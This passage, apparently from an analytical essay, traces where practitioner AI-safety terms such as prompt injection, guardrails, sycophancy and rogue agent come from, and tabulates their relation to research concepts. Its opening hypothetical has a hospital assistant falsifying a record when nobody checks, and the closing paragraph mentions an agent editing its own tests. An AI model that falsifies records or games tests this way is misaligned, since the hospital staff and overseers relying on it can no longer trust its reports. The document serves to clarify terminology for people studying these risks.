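People who use the same term differently can wrongly believe they agree. Suppose a hospital asks a vendor for an aligned assistant, and the vendor says it has one. The vendor means that the assistant's instructions contain the hospital's goals, but the hospital's safety adviser thinks it means that the assistant will pursue those goals even when nobody is checking. The hospital and vendor sign a contract and discover the difference only when the assistant falsifies a record.

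Grinnell's museum required collectors to follow his methods and record where and when they had caught each animal, whether or not they accepted his theory. Those records made the specimens useful to him. This contract has no similar requirement. Loose terms are safe when they come with something specific, such as an example attack, a log or a list of actions the software will block. The hospital could keep the word "aligned" if the contract also stated which tests the assistant must pass and what happens if it fails. A shared form for reporting incidents would probably do more good than a shared definition of "alignment", and people could agree on the form sooner.

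### Where each term came from

The table assigns the main practitioner terms to the four relations: rediscovery, common source, borrowing and relabelling. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for each assignment.

| Practitioner term | Closest research concept | Relation | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail metric | Outer alignment | Common source | Microsoft's experimenters cite evolutionary computing and older management research on metrics | Moderate |
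| Guardrail (language models) | Control | Common source | Barriers are an old engineering idea, and NVIDIA's design came from earlier chatbots | Weak |
| Prompt injection | Adversarial examples | Borrowing, by researchers from practitioners | Dated posts, then academic papers and lab training under the same name | Strong |
| Context engineering | No close equivalent | Relabelling | Its promoters presented it as a better name for prompt engineering | Strong |
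| Context rot | Known decline on long inputs | Rediscovery | A dated comment with a tentative name and a homemade workaround | Moderate |
| Session drift | Reward hacking | Rediscovery | A different diagnosis and remedy, but no record of what its author had read | Weak |
| Spec-driven development | Outer alignment | Common source | Kiro's format comes from requirements engineering | Moderate |
| Constitution (Spec Kit) | Anthropic's constitution | Common source | Numbered articles and amendments, as in political constitutions | Weak |
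| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | Borrowing, by practitioners from researchers | Research from 2021 to 2023, then OpenAI's public explanation | Strong |
| Excessive agency | Penalties for gaining influence | Common source | OWASP relies on security principles from 1975 | Moderate |
| Rogue agent | Misalignment and scheming | Borrowing, by practitioners from researchers | OWASP and vendors use the research terms in their definitions | Moderate |
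| Intent engineering | Outer and intent alignment | Common source | Its authors cite management methods, and some also cite Anthropic | Moderate |
| Stop command, kill switch | Corrigibility | Common source | Emergency stops on machines are much older than either | Weak |

No common source is rated "strong" because usually only its link to one of the two fields is documented. For example, OWASP clearly took least privilege from computer security, but it is much less clear that Amodei and colleagues had it in mind when they suggested penalties for gaining influence. Some rows are also simplified. Most vendors of spec-driven development drew on software engineering, but Grove brought in ideas from alignment research.

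Rediscovery has the least evidence behind it. The best example is "context rot", but that term concerns how well models use long inputs, not their goals. "Session drift" would be a rediscovery of an alignment concept if Kjetil J.D. reached it independently, which could have happened by watching an agent edit its tests. But by 2026, METR's reports on reward hacking had been public for a year, and a programmer could easily have come across the idea without remembering where.
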